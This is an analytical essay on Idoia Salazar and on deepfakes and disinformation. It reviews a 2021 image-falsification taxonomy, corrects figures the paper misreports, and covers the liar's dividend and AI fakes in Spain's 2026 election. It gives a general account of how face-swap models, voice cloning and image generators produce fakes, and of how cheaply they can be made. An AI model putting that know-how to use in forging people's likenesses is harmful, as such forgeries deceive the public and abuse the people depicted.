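# Idoia Salazar on deepfakes, disinformation and the threat of AI to public information

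## Who Idoia Salazar is and how she approaches AI and information

Idoia Salazar is a Spanish journalism scholar who works on the ethics and regulation of artificial intelligence. She founded and presides over OdiseIA, the Spanish Observatory of the Social and Ethical Impact of Artificial Intelligence, and has taught for years at CEU San Pablo University in Madrid. One of her subjects is the use of AI to falsify images, video and sound. This affects her own profession because newspapers and broadcasters long treated photographs as proof, and anyone with the right software can now produce a photograph of something that never happened. Her most detailed treatment of the problem is *Una nueva taxonomía del uso de la imagen en la conformación interesada* (Gómez-de-Ágreda, Feijóo and Salazar-García, 2021), a paper on the use of images in disinformation campaigns.

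### Career and interests

Salazar has a doctorate in journalism and came to AI from the media. ESMH's *Scientist*, an early profile of her by the European Science-Media Hub, lists a post as project coordinator and head of research and development at Prisa Digital, part of the Spanish media group Prisa. At CEU San Pablo she led SIMPAIR, a research group on the social impact of AI and robotics. Her books also moved from information to AI. An early one explains how to find online information that search engines miss, and another covers the effect of robots and AI on the future. The two later ones are a guide to coexistence between humans and "artificial beings" and a collection of stories about AI.

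ESMH describes her as a co-founder of OdiseIA, while later biographies call her its founder. Tech Show Madrid's *Idoia Salazar*, an undated speaker's biography, says she took part in the Spanish government's regulatory sandbox (a supervised trial of AI rules) and helped design a national AI seal and AESIA, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence. The biography presents all of this as current work, but the design of AESIA must be over, since the agency now exists.

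Salazar certainly led the observatory in late 2026. In a press release of 5 October, OdiseIA (2026) named her as president and CEO of OdiseIA4Good, the organisation into which OdiseIA has evolved, and in December the news agency EFE still described her in a caption as the observatory's president and founder. Her other posts are harder to date. Tech Show Madrid lists her as director of a public chair in generative AI at CEU San Pablo and a member of expert groups at the European Parliament, the World Economic Forum and UNESCO. The October release mentions the chair but not its director.

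These roles give Salazar a stake in some of her advice, though that does not make the advice wrong. She helped to build the regulatory system she backs, and she calls for education while heading an organisation that runs training programmes. She also has links to business, which bear on her support for responsible companies. The chair at CEU San Pablo awards a prize with the consultancy Deloitte, and Salazar has had a role at a private company, Raight.ai.

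### Disinformation, synthetic media and deepfakes

*Disinformation* is misleading information that somebody designs or uses to deceive. Gómez-de-Ágreda and colleagues take their definition from the philosopher Don Fallis, who considers it essential that disinformation does not mislead by accident. A newspaper that prints the wrong date by mistake is therefore not spreading disinformation. The three authors cite a case of disinformation from 2020, in which foreign services planted slanted stories about NATO on the websites of Western media. Disinformation of this kind does not require AI.

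*Synthetic media* is any image, video, sound or text that AI generates, whether or not anyone means to deceive with it. *Cuánto puede impactar la IA en la desinformación* (Gonzalo, 2024) gives an example from a Catalan election campaign. The party Ciudadanos put up posters showing an AI-generated handshake between Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, and the Catalan separatist leader Carles Puigdemont. The party disclosed in tiny type that the image was AI-generated, so it could claim that it had deceived nobody, but people across the street might have missed the disclosure.

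A *deepfake* is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI so that it falsely appears authentic. Medrano (2026), in *Deepfakes*, includes imitations of voices and movements as well as faces. A deepfake can do harm without being disinformation in the political sense. In September 2023 dozens of teenagers in Almendralejo, a town of 35,000 people in Extremadura, said they had received naked pictures of themselves. Euronews (2023) reported that someone had taken ordinary photographs from their Instagram accounts, removed the clothes with an AI app and shared the results in WhatsApp groups. The pictures harmed the girls whether or not anyone believed they were real. Other deepfakes are plainly disinformation too. ISMS Forum, a Spanish information security association, lists the calls that American voters received during the 2024 election campaign in an imitation of Joe Biden's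 voice.

Sources differ on whether some borderline cases are deepfakes. After Spain's general election of July 2023, someone put the faces of politicians from the far-right party Vox on Hitler and his entourage in the famous bunker scene from *Downfall*, a film about Hitler's last days. *Imágenes falsas, efectos reales* (2024), a study of deepfakes as political violence against women, counts the clip as a deepfake because of how it was made. Nobody could mistake it for a real recording, so on the definition above it is synthetic media and satire. The 2021 paper differs again, limiting the word to deep alterations of existing material and putting wholly generated images in a separate category.

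Making a deepfake starts with a model that learns a person's features from pictures or recordings and then generates new frames or sound. The classic method of *face swapping* needs pictures of two people, such as an actor and a politician. One part of the model, the encoder, compresses every face into a short list of numbers. Two decoders learn to rebuild faces from these lists, one for the actor and one for the politician. Because both decoders share the encoder, the numbers come to represent things any face has, such as the angle of the head, the shape of the mouth and the lighting. The forger then encodes a frame of the actor and runs the result through the politician's decoder, which produces the politician's face with the actor's expression, ready to blend into the original frame. The program repeats this for the whole video.

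*Lip syncing* redraws only the mouth, so that genuine footage of a speech fits words the speaker never said. In *puppeteering*, a performer's movements control the head and expression of another person, who keeps their own face. A voice-cloning model learns the sound and rhythm of a voice from recordings and can then read out any text in that voice. Many newer image generators start from random noise instead of existing footage and remove the noise step by step, guided by a written description, until a picture is left.

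### The use and not the technology

Salazar generally holds that the problem with AI is how people use it, not the technology itself. She and her co-authors reached this conclusion in 2021, when they wrote that advanced AI techniques, including deepfakes, can feed disinformation but can also improve journalists' work. They applied the same idea when they classified false images by the forger's purpose as well as the technique, because they considered the intended effects more important than the method.

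This is hard to dispute as a statement about blame. Closely related software can produce both a joke about Vox and a fake nude of a schoolgirl. In a set of slides on fraud, the Banco de España lists medicine, accessibility, cinema and education among the ethical uses of deepfakes, and impersonation, bullying, disinformation and scams among the fraudulent ones. Following earlier research, Gómez-de-Ágreda and colleagues also point out that disinformation campaigns usually widen existing rifts in a society rather than create new ones.

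It works less well as a guide to what anyone should do. An app that undresses the people in photographs has few innocent uses, and a government that wants to protect teenagers has good reason to act against the app as well as its users. The 2021 paper offers some support for this objection. It describes the arrival of AI as a qualitative leap beyond conventional disinformation, and notes that only people with the right technology and resources could once manipulate images. A tool that makes a certain kind of lie easy for everybody changes the situation, whoever is to blame for each lie.

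Ramón López de Mántaras, a pioneer of AI research in Spain, took that objection much further in November 2023, when the magazine *TELOS* put three questions to six Spanish specialists, including Salazar. In Sales (2023), *Desafíos y oportunidades de la IA*, he predicted that a court will one day be unable to use a video of someone committing a crime because no one will be able to tell whether it is real. He thought the problem would be hard to solve while generative AI continues, and said he was more pessimistic than optimistic for the first time in his life. His worry applies even if most people behave well, because a modest number of convincing fakes is enough to lower the value of every honest recording.

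Salazar was calmer. She told Sales that the ethical challenges of AI are the same as those of human ethics. She named human oversight as one of the main challenges, since people tend to trust machines too much, and asked for transparency in generative AI so that everyone can see that a machine produced the output. She did not mention deepfakes, fake news or disinformation, though four of the six specialists did. This is a little surprising, since she is the only journalism scholar among the six to have co-written a long paper on the subject.

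Yet she also wanted companies to adopt ethical criteria to ensure that AI is used appropriately "from the design" onwards. This is hard to reconcile with the maxim about use, because designers would have little to answer for if all the fault lay with users. Her position seems to be that AI is not bad in itself and that the people who build it share the duty to prevent harm with the people who use it. This is more defensible than the maxim, and it allows for rules about products.

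### Less fear

By 2026 Salazar was stressing the harm of rejecting AI. Casado (2026) interviewed her for EFE in September, in an article titled *Idoia Salazar (OdiseIA): La humanidad desaparecerá, pero si no aprovecha la IA*. The headline attributes to her the warning that humanity will disappear if it does not take advantage of AI. The summary makes a milder claim, that the world cannot deal with climate change or health crises without the best technologies. One can accept that claim and still be just as worried about false images, because developing a new drug does not require that anyone be free to clone a voice, even if the same general-purpose model can increasingly help with both.

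OdiseIA4Human followed two weeks later. OdiseIA describes it as an international movement, and Salazar is its spokesperson. It calls for less "paralysing fear" and more shared responsibility. Its central idea is "human–human alignment". Researchers use "alignment" to mean making AI act in line with human values, and OdiseIA argues that people must first agree on which values to protect and what limits to set. Salazar said in the release that people had been right to spend years talking about the risks, and that society now had to agree on the future it wants.

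The programme is mostly about work. It consists of a report on AI and jobs from 2027 to 2030, with a look ahead to 2035; a competition to invent new professions; a summit on 23 February 2027; and an open community. It does not cover false images or disinformation. The call for human–human alignment also has a weakness as a response to disinformation. People who run disinformation campaigns know that others want to protect the truth, but they have other aims, and wider agreement on values among everybody else would not bind them.

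Spanish journalists were already familiar with the idea that fear is a form of paralysis. Miguel Ángel Aguilar used it in his prologue to the Asociación de Periodistas Europeos' *La inteligencia artificial y su impacto en el periodismo* (2024), the proceedings of a November 2023 conference. He argued that the possible abuse of AI is no more reason to ban it than nuclear weapons are a reason to give up nuclear medicine. At the same conference, Diego Carcedo, the association's president, complained about an AI-generated picture of protesters confronting the police in Madrid, when real photographs of those protests were available. His complaint fits Salazar's maxim well, because he was annoyed that somebody chose to use the fake.

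In December 2026, *Idoia Salazar, directora del Observatorio de la IA* (Baena, 2026), an EFE interview, quoted her in its headline as saying "No AI loves you; it only calculates you." She warned that AI models can simulate empathy and affection, and that people should not confuse their answers with emotions. She had already written a short article for Bifurcaciones' *Inteligencia artificial* on whether a robot could be capable of love. That issue dates from 2023 at the earliest, because its editors had help from GPT-4. Her advice resembles her 2023 request that people be able to see when a machine is behind the output, although a chatbot's warm reply is not a deepfake and need not involve forgery.

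### The record of her statements

Salazar's public record on false images is lopsided. The 2021 paper is long, but its three authors share responsibility for every claim, so no passage can be attributed to her alone. Co-author Ángel Gómez de Ágreda listed the Ministry of Defence among his affiliations, and the paper draws heavily on military writing about *influence operations*, which are organised campaigns, often by states, to change what a population perceives and decides. The paper is a literature review and includes no original experiment on whether false images change people's minds. It is also old for this field. The journal received it in April 2020 and accepted it that July, before the public had programs that generate photorealistic images from text.

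The rest consists of shorter remarks, mostly to the press, in which she also touches on elections, journalism, the law and education. The statements that show her general approach are these:

| Date | Occasion | Bearing on false images |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Paper by Gómez-de-Ágreda and colleagues | Direct: deepfakes and other images in disinformation |
| November 2023 | Answers to Sales in *TELOS* | Indirect: people should see that a machine made the output |
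| 20 September 2026 | EFE interview with Casado | Background: the need for AI in global crises |
| 5 October 2026 | Launch of OdiseIA4Human by OdiseIA | Background: less fear, agreement on values |
| 4 December 2026 | EFE interview, Baena | Indirect: simulated affection is not emotion |

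## How the 2021 paper classifies falsified images

Gómez-de-Ágreda and colleagues wanted a classification that would help people decide which false images to tackle first, because nobody has the resources to tackle them all. They drew on their own work in expert groups and searched Google Scholar for publications from 2018 to 2020 that mentioned disinformation, deception or deepfakes together with images or video. The search returned more than 15,000 results, including 426 connected with the Spanish-speaking world, and a manual check left 330 relevant articles.

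The books, reports and military texts the authors added are harder to retrace. They wrote that there is no standard way to search this material and that their positions gave them access to most of what mattered. Gómez de Ágreda was leading a team of more than thirty specialists who were defining the "cognitive domain", the part of a conflict that concerns perceptions and decisions, for Spain's armed forces. Perhaps for this reason, the authors treat false images mainly as weapons in a conflict and say much less about their use in private cruelty.

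The authors took the usual classification of falsified images from Garimella and Eckles's *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups* (2020), a study of WhatsApp in India. It had three classes: decontextualised images (genuine images presented as if they showed another time, place or event), memes and manipulated images. The authors thought it missed the subtler kinds of manipulation, which they considered the most contentious. They also borrowed from Paris and Donovan's *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (2019), which placed techniques on a spectrum and coined the term "cheap fake" for a manipulation that needs only simple software, or none.

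### The degree of manipulation

The paper's first axis has six steps, starting with decontextualised images, which need no alteration. During the unrest in Catalonia, people shared a photograph of riots in Chile and another of a miners' demonstration as if both showed Catalan separatists. Passing off a lookalike as the real person also belongs to this step.

A *partial* image has the right time and place but leaves out something that changes the meaning. The paper's example is an Associated Press photograph of soldiers. The left side alone seems to show one soldier about to shoot another, while the right side alone shows a soldier giving someone a drink from a canteen. Tight shots that make a thin crowd look dense work the same way, and according to the paper, they were widely used early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

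*Retouched* images include videos played at the wrong speed. In 2019 somebody slowed down footage of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, so that she appeared drunk. One copy on Facebook had more than 2.5 million views when Good Morning America reported on it. The authors compare this with the trial of the policemen who beat Rodney King, where the court saw the beating in slow motion. This made King's reactions to the blows look like attempts to get up and resist, and the jury acquitted the officers.

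A *digitally altered* image is one in which the forger has used software to change what the picture shows. In one of the paper's cases, somebody edited a photograph of a Jewish cemetery to show a German military vehicle, as if its crew had vandalised the graves. The line between retouching and alteration is not very firm, since the authors call another photograph "retouched" even though the forger added a swastika tattoo to a policeman's arm.

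The fifth category is *deepfakes*, a term the paper uses in the narrower sense of altered material. It cites a well-known fake video of Barack Obama and a voice clone used to trick the head of a British energy company into paying $240,000 in 2019. The last category is images that a program *generates from nothing*, such as portraits of people who do not exist, which are useful for fake social media profiles.

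This scheme ranks images reasonably well by how much technology a forger needs, but poorly by how far the result is from the truth. An untouched photograph of a Chilean riot with a caption placing it in Catalonia misleads people more than a synthetic portrait of a person who doesn't exist. The scheme also has no obvious place for a genuine photograph of a celebrity with an invented quotation printed on top. The old classification would have called this a meme, but the 2021 paper dropped that class.

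### The purpose

The second axis has four purposes: satire, advertising or propaganda, disinformation, and the manipulation or construction of a narrative. The authors include satire because people can mistake it for fact, but acknowledge that other scholars leave it out because satirists do not intend to deceive. Their example of constructing a narrative is doctored historical footage, which can support a revised version of the past.

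Disinformation and narrative are difficult to separate. Elsewhere the paper describes disinformation as a process that succeeds once its story takes over the public debate, which sounds very much like constructing a narrative. The distinction may be one of scale, between a single lie and a whole account of events.

A face swap shows why the authors wanted a second axis. Suppose someone puts a politician's face on an actor. The clip can be legal satire if it is an obvious joke. A rival party could use it in an advertisement, and a foreign service could release it as a leaked recording to make voters believe the politician had taken a bribe. The software and perhaps even the frames are the same each time. The authors add a pornographic version, which they describe as a criminal attack on the victim's honour and reputation.

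The pornographic version is also hard to place in the paper's scheme. It is not satire or advertising and, like the Almendralejo pictures, it need not deceive anyone or support any narrative. The voice clone used to steal $240,000 does not fit well either. The paper mentions criminal purposes when it discusses the more dangerous half of its diagram, but its four purposes include neither sexual abuse nor theft, even though it says that the word "deepfake" became popular through pornography.

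### The four quadrants

A diagram combines the two axes, with technology on the vertical and purpose on the horizontal. Deepfakes and wholly generated images are in the upper half, and decontextualised, partial and retouched images are in the lower half.

| | Satire, advertising or propaganda | Disinformation or construction of a narrative |
|---|---|---|
| **Advanced AI** | Marketing: large corporations and political parties, which promote themselves or discredit rivals | Influence operations: mostly states |
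| **Widely available techniques** | Attention: social media users who create and spread false images | Conflict: interest groups without the latest technology |

The 2021 paper expresses most concern about the right-hand column, especially states that use advanced AI there. A forger needs only a temporary technical lead, because the public and its leaders may react before investigators can prove that a video is false or find out who made it.

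They wrote that the diagram shows only which tools each group can most easily obtain and which purposes the tools best serve. They did not mean the quadrants as strict borders, and wrote that attention seekers also use deepfakes and states also use decontextualised images. They called the taxonomy imperfect and in need of constant revision. This looseness makes the taxonomy harder to refute with a single counterexample, but less useful for working out who is behind a given image.

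### Checking the figures

The paper does not exaggerate how common deepfakes were in 2020. Its authors thought deepfakes were still marginal, or at least rarely detected, and wrote that forgers usually use the simplest technique that works. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cheap fake* supports this, citing a report by the American broadcaster NPR that deepfakes were largely absent from that year's US presidential election because cheap fakes worked well enough. The two studies the paper uses for its figures also support the general point, but the paper misreports several of their details.

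The 2021 paper attributes the WhatsApp study to Harvard, but Garimella and Eckles, who conducted it, worked at MIT. The confusion may come from the journal, which Harvard publishes. According to the published version, *Images and misinformation in political groups*, they collected 1.6 million images from more than 5,000 public groups between October 2018 and June 2019, a period that included a national election. Three journalists then examined 2,500 of the images, 500 chosen at random and the 2,000 most shared. After weighting the results to account for this mix, the researchers estimated that misinformation made up about 13% of all image shares.

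The 2021 paper contrasts this 13% with a "general prevalence" of 10%, but the original contains no such comparison. The 13% combines the 10% that the journalists recognised as obviously false and the 3% that fact-checkers had already debunked. The true share could be higher, since the journalists could not settle about 42% of image shares. It could also be quite different elsewhere, because the groups were all political and about a quarter of them apparently belonged to the ruling BJP or its unofficial supporters, compared with 5% for the main opposition party.

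In Garimella and Eckles's data, old images taken out of context made up roughly 34% of the misinformation, memes 30% and photoshopped images 10%. Gómez-de-Ágreda and colleagues repeat these numbers correctly but call the memes satirical. Garimella and Eckles do describe memes as funny, but they define them by their false statistics or quotations, and their examples are a fake Bill Gates quote and a fake BBC poll. Classifying such memes as satire puts them in the less worrying half of the diagram, and a fake poll before an election does not belong there.

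In a passage about detecting deepfakes, the paper also cites the study for an AI model that reaches 95% accuracy. But the model had to recognise misinformation of any kind in WhatsApp images, and its accuracy fell as low as 55% on images from a different period.

The other source, *Types, sources, and claims of COVID-19 misinformation* (Reuters Institute, 2020) by J. Scott Brennen and colleagues, analysed 225 claims that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading in the first three months of 2020. In 59% of cases, somebody had twisted or reused existing material, and these cases drew 87% of the social media interactions. Complete inventions made up 38% of cases and drew 12% of interactions. The researchers found no deepfakes. Much of the material was text, including one widely shared post of medical advice from somebody's uncle, so the 59% is not a count of altered images.

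The 2021 paper misreports two other figures. It attributes 20% of the misinformation and almost 70% of the interactions to interest groups, but the original Reuters Institute figures are for politicians, celebrities and other prominent people. It also describes almost 40% of the misinformation as borrowing the credibility of bodies such as the World Health Organization. The Reuters Institute's 39% refers to false claims about what governments and such bodies were doing, and those claims usually challenged the authorities.

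The first mistake affects how well the quadrants seem to fit the pandemic. The corrected figure shows that famous and powerful people reached a huge audience with misinformation that needed no AI, so even in 2020 a person's power was a poor guide to the technology they would use. If interest groups had driven most of the engagement with simple material, the lower right quadrant would have seemed to describe the pandemic well.

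### After the generators became cheap

The diagram reserved its upper half for states, corporations and parties because few others had access to the technology. In 2021 the authors wrote that most of the algorithms were not yet available to the general public because they needed too much computing power, although they listed several free face-swapping programs and expected deepfakes to spread as costs fell. Deepfakes have since spread as they expected, and the fall in costs has removed the reason for reserving the upper half.

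*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) describes thousands of public models for making images of particular people. Many are small add-ons that let a general image generator depict one person. Some creators needed only 20 photographs, and according to one video tutorial, the training would take 15 minutes with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a consumer laptop can provide. People who do not want to learn the method can pay someone else. Sina Finance's *25元就能做1条AI换脸视频* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a reporter for the Chinese business daily Yicai bought a video with a swapped face and voice for 25 yuan, less than four dollars, and posted it on several major platforms without difficulty.

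Attention seekers have also moved into the upper half of the diagram. BFM.ru's *ИИ-видео вновь заполонили соцсети* (2026) reports on fully scripted AI videos that are aimed at young people and get millions of views. States have moved horizontally on the diagram. In *De los memes a los ‘deepfakes’* (2025), Magallón describes how the White House posted AI images of Donald Trump as pope and as a Jedi knight. Nobody was supposed to believe the images, so they look like satire, but Magallón sees such memes as part of a strategy of offering fiction as an alternative to facts. On that reading, they belong on both sides of the diagram.

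People still use the simpler methods even though AI generators are cheap. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, studied about 150,000 cases from X in which users had written a Community Note, a correction attached to a misleading post. Genuine media with a false description accounted for 60% of the image cases and 76% of the video cases. AI-generated material accounted for 16% and 13%, and its volume tended to jump when companies released new generators or made them free. The researchers sorted the posts using keywords and an AI model. In a manual check of 600 posts, 87% to 95% of the labels were confirmed, depending on the category. The AI share is probably an underestimate because the data excludes fakes that no user noticed.

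The older evidence is most dated on how far falsified images spread. Gómez-de-Ágreda and colleagues concluded from the Covid-19 data that altered material spreads further than wholly invented material. Chrysidis and colleagues looked at the 1% of posts with the most interactions each month and found AI-generated images there about 1.6 times as often as their overall share would predict, while genuine images with false descriptions appeared slightly less often than expected. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) also found higher engagement with AI-generated misinformation on X. Both newer studies depend on Community Notes, and neither is directly comparable with a small sample of pandemic claims, but a regulator would be wrong to keep assuming that wholly invented images rarely spread.

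Later research gives more support to the *partial* category. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *MMMMM*, classified almost 27,000 misleading posts with images in seven languages. The most common type was "slanted", meaning images that give a biased impression of the truth. This category is broader than misleading crops, since it includes exaggerated captions and pseudoscience, but the finding supports the 2021 paper's decision to separate selective truth from a false time or place. They also had to add a class for false text inside images, which the 2021 scheme lacked because it dropped memes.

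In practice, purpose is a less reliable criterion than technique. Borenstein and colleagues left intent out because nobody can reliably infer it from the content alone, and the Reuters Institute's researchers had met the same difficulty in 2020. Even technique is hard to agree on. When two of the *MMMMM* researchers labelled the same 100 posts, they chose the same main mechanism only 65% of the time. One alternative is to classify an image by its effect on the audience, which a fact-checker can judge without knowing who made the image or why. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) assessed 112 AI-made or AI-altered items from January 2025 to March 2026 and judged that only 18 created a merely "narrowly inaccurate" understanding.

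Purpose still matters when the maker is known, as the face swap shows, but an advanced technique no longer implies a powerful author. The picture of the Jewish cemetery already gave reason to doubt that inference. It was a fairly ordinary edit, yet the paper took the case from coverage of the campaign that planted stories against NATO on real news sites. The difficult part was getting the picture onto websites that people trusted, which a cheap image generator does not do.

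## How falsified images harm journalism, elections and public trust

Gómez-de-Ágreda and colleagues worry less about any single false image than about the combined effect of many on trust. Their argument, spread over several parts of the paper, is roughly that people treat images as proof and AI lets forgers produce convincing false proof. They add that investigators often expose a fake only after it has done its damage, and that people then begin to doubt genuine images too, until the public has no shared basis for judging what happened.

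Salazar's press remarks add little to this argument. The most relevant is her 2023 comment to Sales that people tend to trust machines too much. That is nearly the opposite worry, but both could be right, since someone who believes whatever a chatbot says can still refuse to believe a real photograph.

### Images as proof

Gómez-de-Ágreda and colleagues write that a newspaper's printed word once stood for unquestionable truth, especially when a picture accompanied it as final proof. They add that images appeal to emotion more directly than text does, and that news on social media goes out of date so quickly that a forgery need not be very good. The popularity of decontextualised images supports their argument. An old photograph of a riot deceives people because the riot really happened and few of them check where it took place.

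Readers have never relied on pictures alone. A newspaper reader in 1980 could not inspect a photograph's negative, and trusted the editors who printed it. The authors partly concede this when they call the reputation of news organisations the only real barrier left to distributing news, true or false. They also describe internet users who go along with manipulation because it spares them uncomfortable facts, and who therefore hardly need a convincing picture. Images probably matter most to people who have neither a firm opinion on the subject nor a publisher they trust.

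### Does AI make the proof more convincing?

In 2021 the authors expected that people would soon be unable to detect manipulation with the naked eye. But they also wrote that a fake that is credible enough works by exploiting how people process information, however sophisticated the technique. If crude fakes are already that credible, better ones would be only slightly more effective.

Spanish fact-checkers broadly took that view when interviewed between February and June 2025. For *Deepfakes y fact-checking*, García-Marín, Noain-Sánchez and Salvat-Martinrey (2026) spoke to 11 people from the country's fact-checking organisations and five academics. The interviewees said that AI fakes were still a minority of the disinformation they saw and usually reinforced stories already circulating with cruder material. One fact-checker said it may be cheaper to share a video out of context than to make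 one with AI. The same person, citing the European Digital Media Observatory, said that 5% to 10% of fact-checks dealt with AI hoaxes, up from 1% or less a few years earlier.

The interviewees were more worried about the kind of fake than the number of fakes. When someone edits a photograph, the original usually exists, and a fact-checker who finds it can publish the two side by side. A wholly generated image has no original, so the fact-checker must look for errors in the picture or show that the event never took place, which is often harder.

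Sixteen interviews can show how professionals see their work but cannot measure how common AI fakes are, and these impressions quickly became outdated. In November 2026, Spanish fact-checkers said AI was being used in disinformation on an unprecedented scale before that month's general election, according to a news agency report in Nasz Dziennik's *Hiszpania* (2026).

### Exposure after the damage

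A forger with a brief technical lead only needs a fake to go undetected until it has had its effect. Gómez-de-Ágreda and colleagues compare such a fake to the supposed evidence the United States used to justify invading Iraq in 2003. The comparison also weakens their case, since the American government needed no AI and its evidence carried weight because of who presented it.

The authors write that social networks spread fake news up to 70 times faster than verified news. They cite Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral's *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018), which contains no such result. Vosoughi and his colleagues traced about 126,000 stories on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. Users were 70% more likely to retweet false stories than true ones, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. The figure of 70 times in the 2021 paper seems to be a mistake for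 70%.

A factor of six still leaves fact-checkers far behind. However, Vosoughi and colleagues included only stories that fact-checking organisations had investigated, so they did not compare false news with the ordinary accurate reporting that nobody checks. They also measured how far stories spread, not how many people believed them.

### The liar's dividend

The *liar's dividend* is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, once people know that convincing fakes exist. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term. A minister filmed taking a bribe, for example, can now call the recording a deepfake instead of having to explain it. The claim needs no proof, because it may be enough that supporters find it possible. Gómez-de-Ágreda and colleagues give two examples of the liar's dividend, but neither fits very well.

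One example is a video in which the Emir of Qatar appeared to speak against his Gulf allies. The authors write that it triggered a break in relations between several Gulf states, and that the Emir called it manipulated. News reports from the time describe a different kind of forgery. In May 2017 hackers broke into the Qatar News Agency and published invented quotations in which the Emir seemed to speak warmly of Iran and Hamas. They didn't need to fake his face or voice, because the quotations appeared as text on the agency's website and social media accounts, and in a ticker beneath footage of a military ceremony he had attended.

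Qatar quickly said that hackers were responsible, but Saudi and Emirati media kept reporting the quotations. On 5 June, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut off relations with Qatar. In July, The Washington Post reported that American intelligence officials believed the Emirates had arranged the hack, which the Emirates denied.

The Emir's denial was apparently true, so his case is not an example of the liar's dividend. It is better evidence that a prompt denial does little to persuade people who have reasons to ignore it. Three of the four states had already withdrawn their ambassadors from Qatar in 2014, and the quotations may have given them an opportunity to act more than a reason. Like the forgers who planted stories against NATO, the hackers relied on a news outlet's reputation and needed very little technology.

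President Ali Bongo of Gabon had a stroke in October 2018 and spent months abroad while officials gave vague accounts of his health. At New Year the government released a video address in which he looked stiff and unlike himself, and opponents called it a deepfake. A week later soldiers seized the state radio station and announced they were taking power. MIT Technology Review reported in October 2019 that forensic analysis had found nothing altered in the video. His stroke would explain his appearance.

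The authors write that suspicion of the video turned into certainty and served to justify the coup that followed. They leave out that the coup failed within hours and that Bongo was still president when their paper appeared. The soldiers also gave a slightly different reason, saying on the radio that the address had strengthened doubts about Bongo's ability to govern. That objection makes sense even if the video was genuine. Genuine evidence did become less convincing in Gabon, but it is not clear that anyone lied. Those who called the video a deepfake may have believed it, since months of official secrecy had given them reason to be suspicious.

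Experiments suggest that the liar's dividend exists but has limits. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno showed more than 15,000 Americans reports of real political scandals, followed in some cases by the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. The claim won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but it largely failed when they had watched it on video. This suggests that people still treated video as proof, as the 2021 paper assumes, and had not yet begun to doubt it, as its authors feared they would. The experiments took place before realistic AI video became cheap to make, so video may now offer less protection against such claims.

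### Losing a shared basis for judgement

Gómez-de-Ágreda and colleagues write that disinformation campaigns usually try to cause discord and confusion more than to convince anyone. They quote Yuri Bezmenov, a KGB defector who said in 1984 that Soviet operations aimed to change people's perception of reality until nobody could reach sensible conclusions, even with plenty of information. They argue that if forgers contaminate enough sources, people come to distrust all of them, and power passes to whoever is best at shaping perceptions.

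For this reason they consider it a mistake to rely on refuting lies one by one, which takes a great deal of work and does not restore trust. A well-designed campaign offers a coherent story, often more coherent than reality, and fills a gap left by official silence. Suppose a voter has seen thirty videos of stolen ballots. If a fact-checker persuades this voter that one is fake, the other twenty-nine still support the same story, and the voter may reasonably wonder why there are so many.

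One expert interviewed by García-Marín and colleagues said that people are growing more disbelieving and already doubt even real news. This is an informed impression, and neither study tracks trust over time. It is also hard to know how much of the loss of trust is due to AI, because García-Marín and colleagues describe a credibility crisis in journalism that was under way by 2016, before deepfakes were common.

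Some of the new doubt may be useful, because the public is better off if many people hesitate before sharing a shocking video. The harm comes when people demand forensic proof only for evidence that embarrasses their own side. Partisans did this long before deepfakes existed, but now they have a respectable excuse for it.

The objection to one-by-one refutation is therefore sound, but it doesn't make fact-checks pointless. A newsroom cannot defend its reputation if it fails to correct a false story about a hospital, for example, on the grounds that a correction would not cure distrust in general. Fact-checkers can also give people accurate information before false claims spread. During Spain's 2026 campaign, the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es explained the safeguards in postal voting and how the electoral roll works, alongside its running list of election hoaxes, *Bulos, desinformaciones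 y contexto sobre las elecciones generales del 29 de noviembre* (2026).

### What the authors ask of journalists

Gómez-de-Ágreda and colleagues accept that journalists no longer control what the public sees, because anyone can publish without going through an editor. They want journalists to stay truthful, cross-check information and bring public debate back to those standards. Following earlier research, they write that verifying information, fighting viral falsehoods and saying how far a source can be trusted have become almost as important as reporting the news. Salazar shares these views as a co-author, but there is little from her alone on how newsrooms should handle false images.

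A newspaper might show how far a source can be trusted by telling readers that a video came from an anonymous account, that its reporters have matched the buildings to a particular street, and that they have not confirmed the date. Readers can then judge the video for themselves and later see whether the newspaper's caution was justified. But admitting these doubts may make the newspaper look less sure of itself than a rival that publishes the same video without caveats.

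Verification also remains slow, manual work. The fact-checkers in the study by García-Marín and colleagues use AI to monitor social networks, transcribe speech and pick out claims worth checking, but they do not trust it to decide whether something is true. One said detection tools are right only some of the time. Another said a toolkit may not last six months because so many new programs appear. The interviewees also complained that platforms restrict access to their data, which makes it harder to trace how a falsehood spread. Careful verification can protect journalists' reputations, but they will often publish well after the forger does.

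### Salazar and the elections of 2026

Salazar appears to have said very little about elections. The 2021 paper touches on them, for instance by repeating a claim that Twitter users shared as many false stories as true ones during the 2016 American campaign. It concludes that a user was as likely to see a false story as a true one. That doesn't follow, because a small group of very active users can account for much of the sharing.

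Her statements from around Spain's general election of 29 November 2026 were about other subjects. She spoke to Casado about global crises in September and backed OdiseIA's 5 October call to move "from alarm to action". The EFE interview about simulated affection appeared five days after the vote.

Two days after OdiseIA's call, fact-checkers at Maldita.es reported that the AI campaign had begun. *La campaña de la IA ya ha arrancado* (2026) describes AI videos that supported a story about rigged postal votes. In one, an old woman hands her envelope to a postal worker, who shreds it. Others show supposed employees of the technology company Indra putting votes into a sack belonging to the governing Socialist party. According to Nasz Dziennik, the honesty of the election had become the main theme of the disinformation by late November.

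The most prominent deepfake was a video posted in October by the conservative People's Party, then the main opposition. In it, AI versions of people linked to the Socialists seemed to confess to wrongdoing. They included Begoña Gómez, the wife of Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez, and the former prime minister José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero. Both have denied wrongdoing in the investigations the video alluded to. According to elDiario.es' *El PSOE estudia demandar al PP por un vídeo hecho con IA* (2026), the party copied the setting of a video by Sánchez and changed his slogan from "lefties and proud" to "dim-witted and proud".

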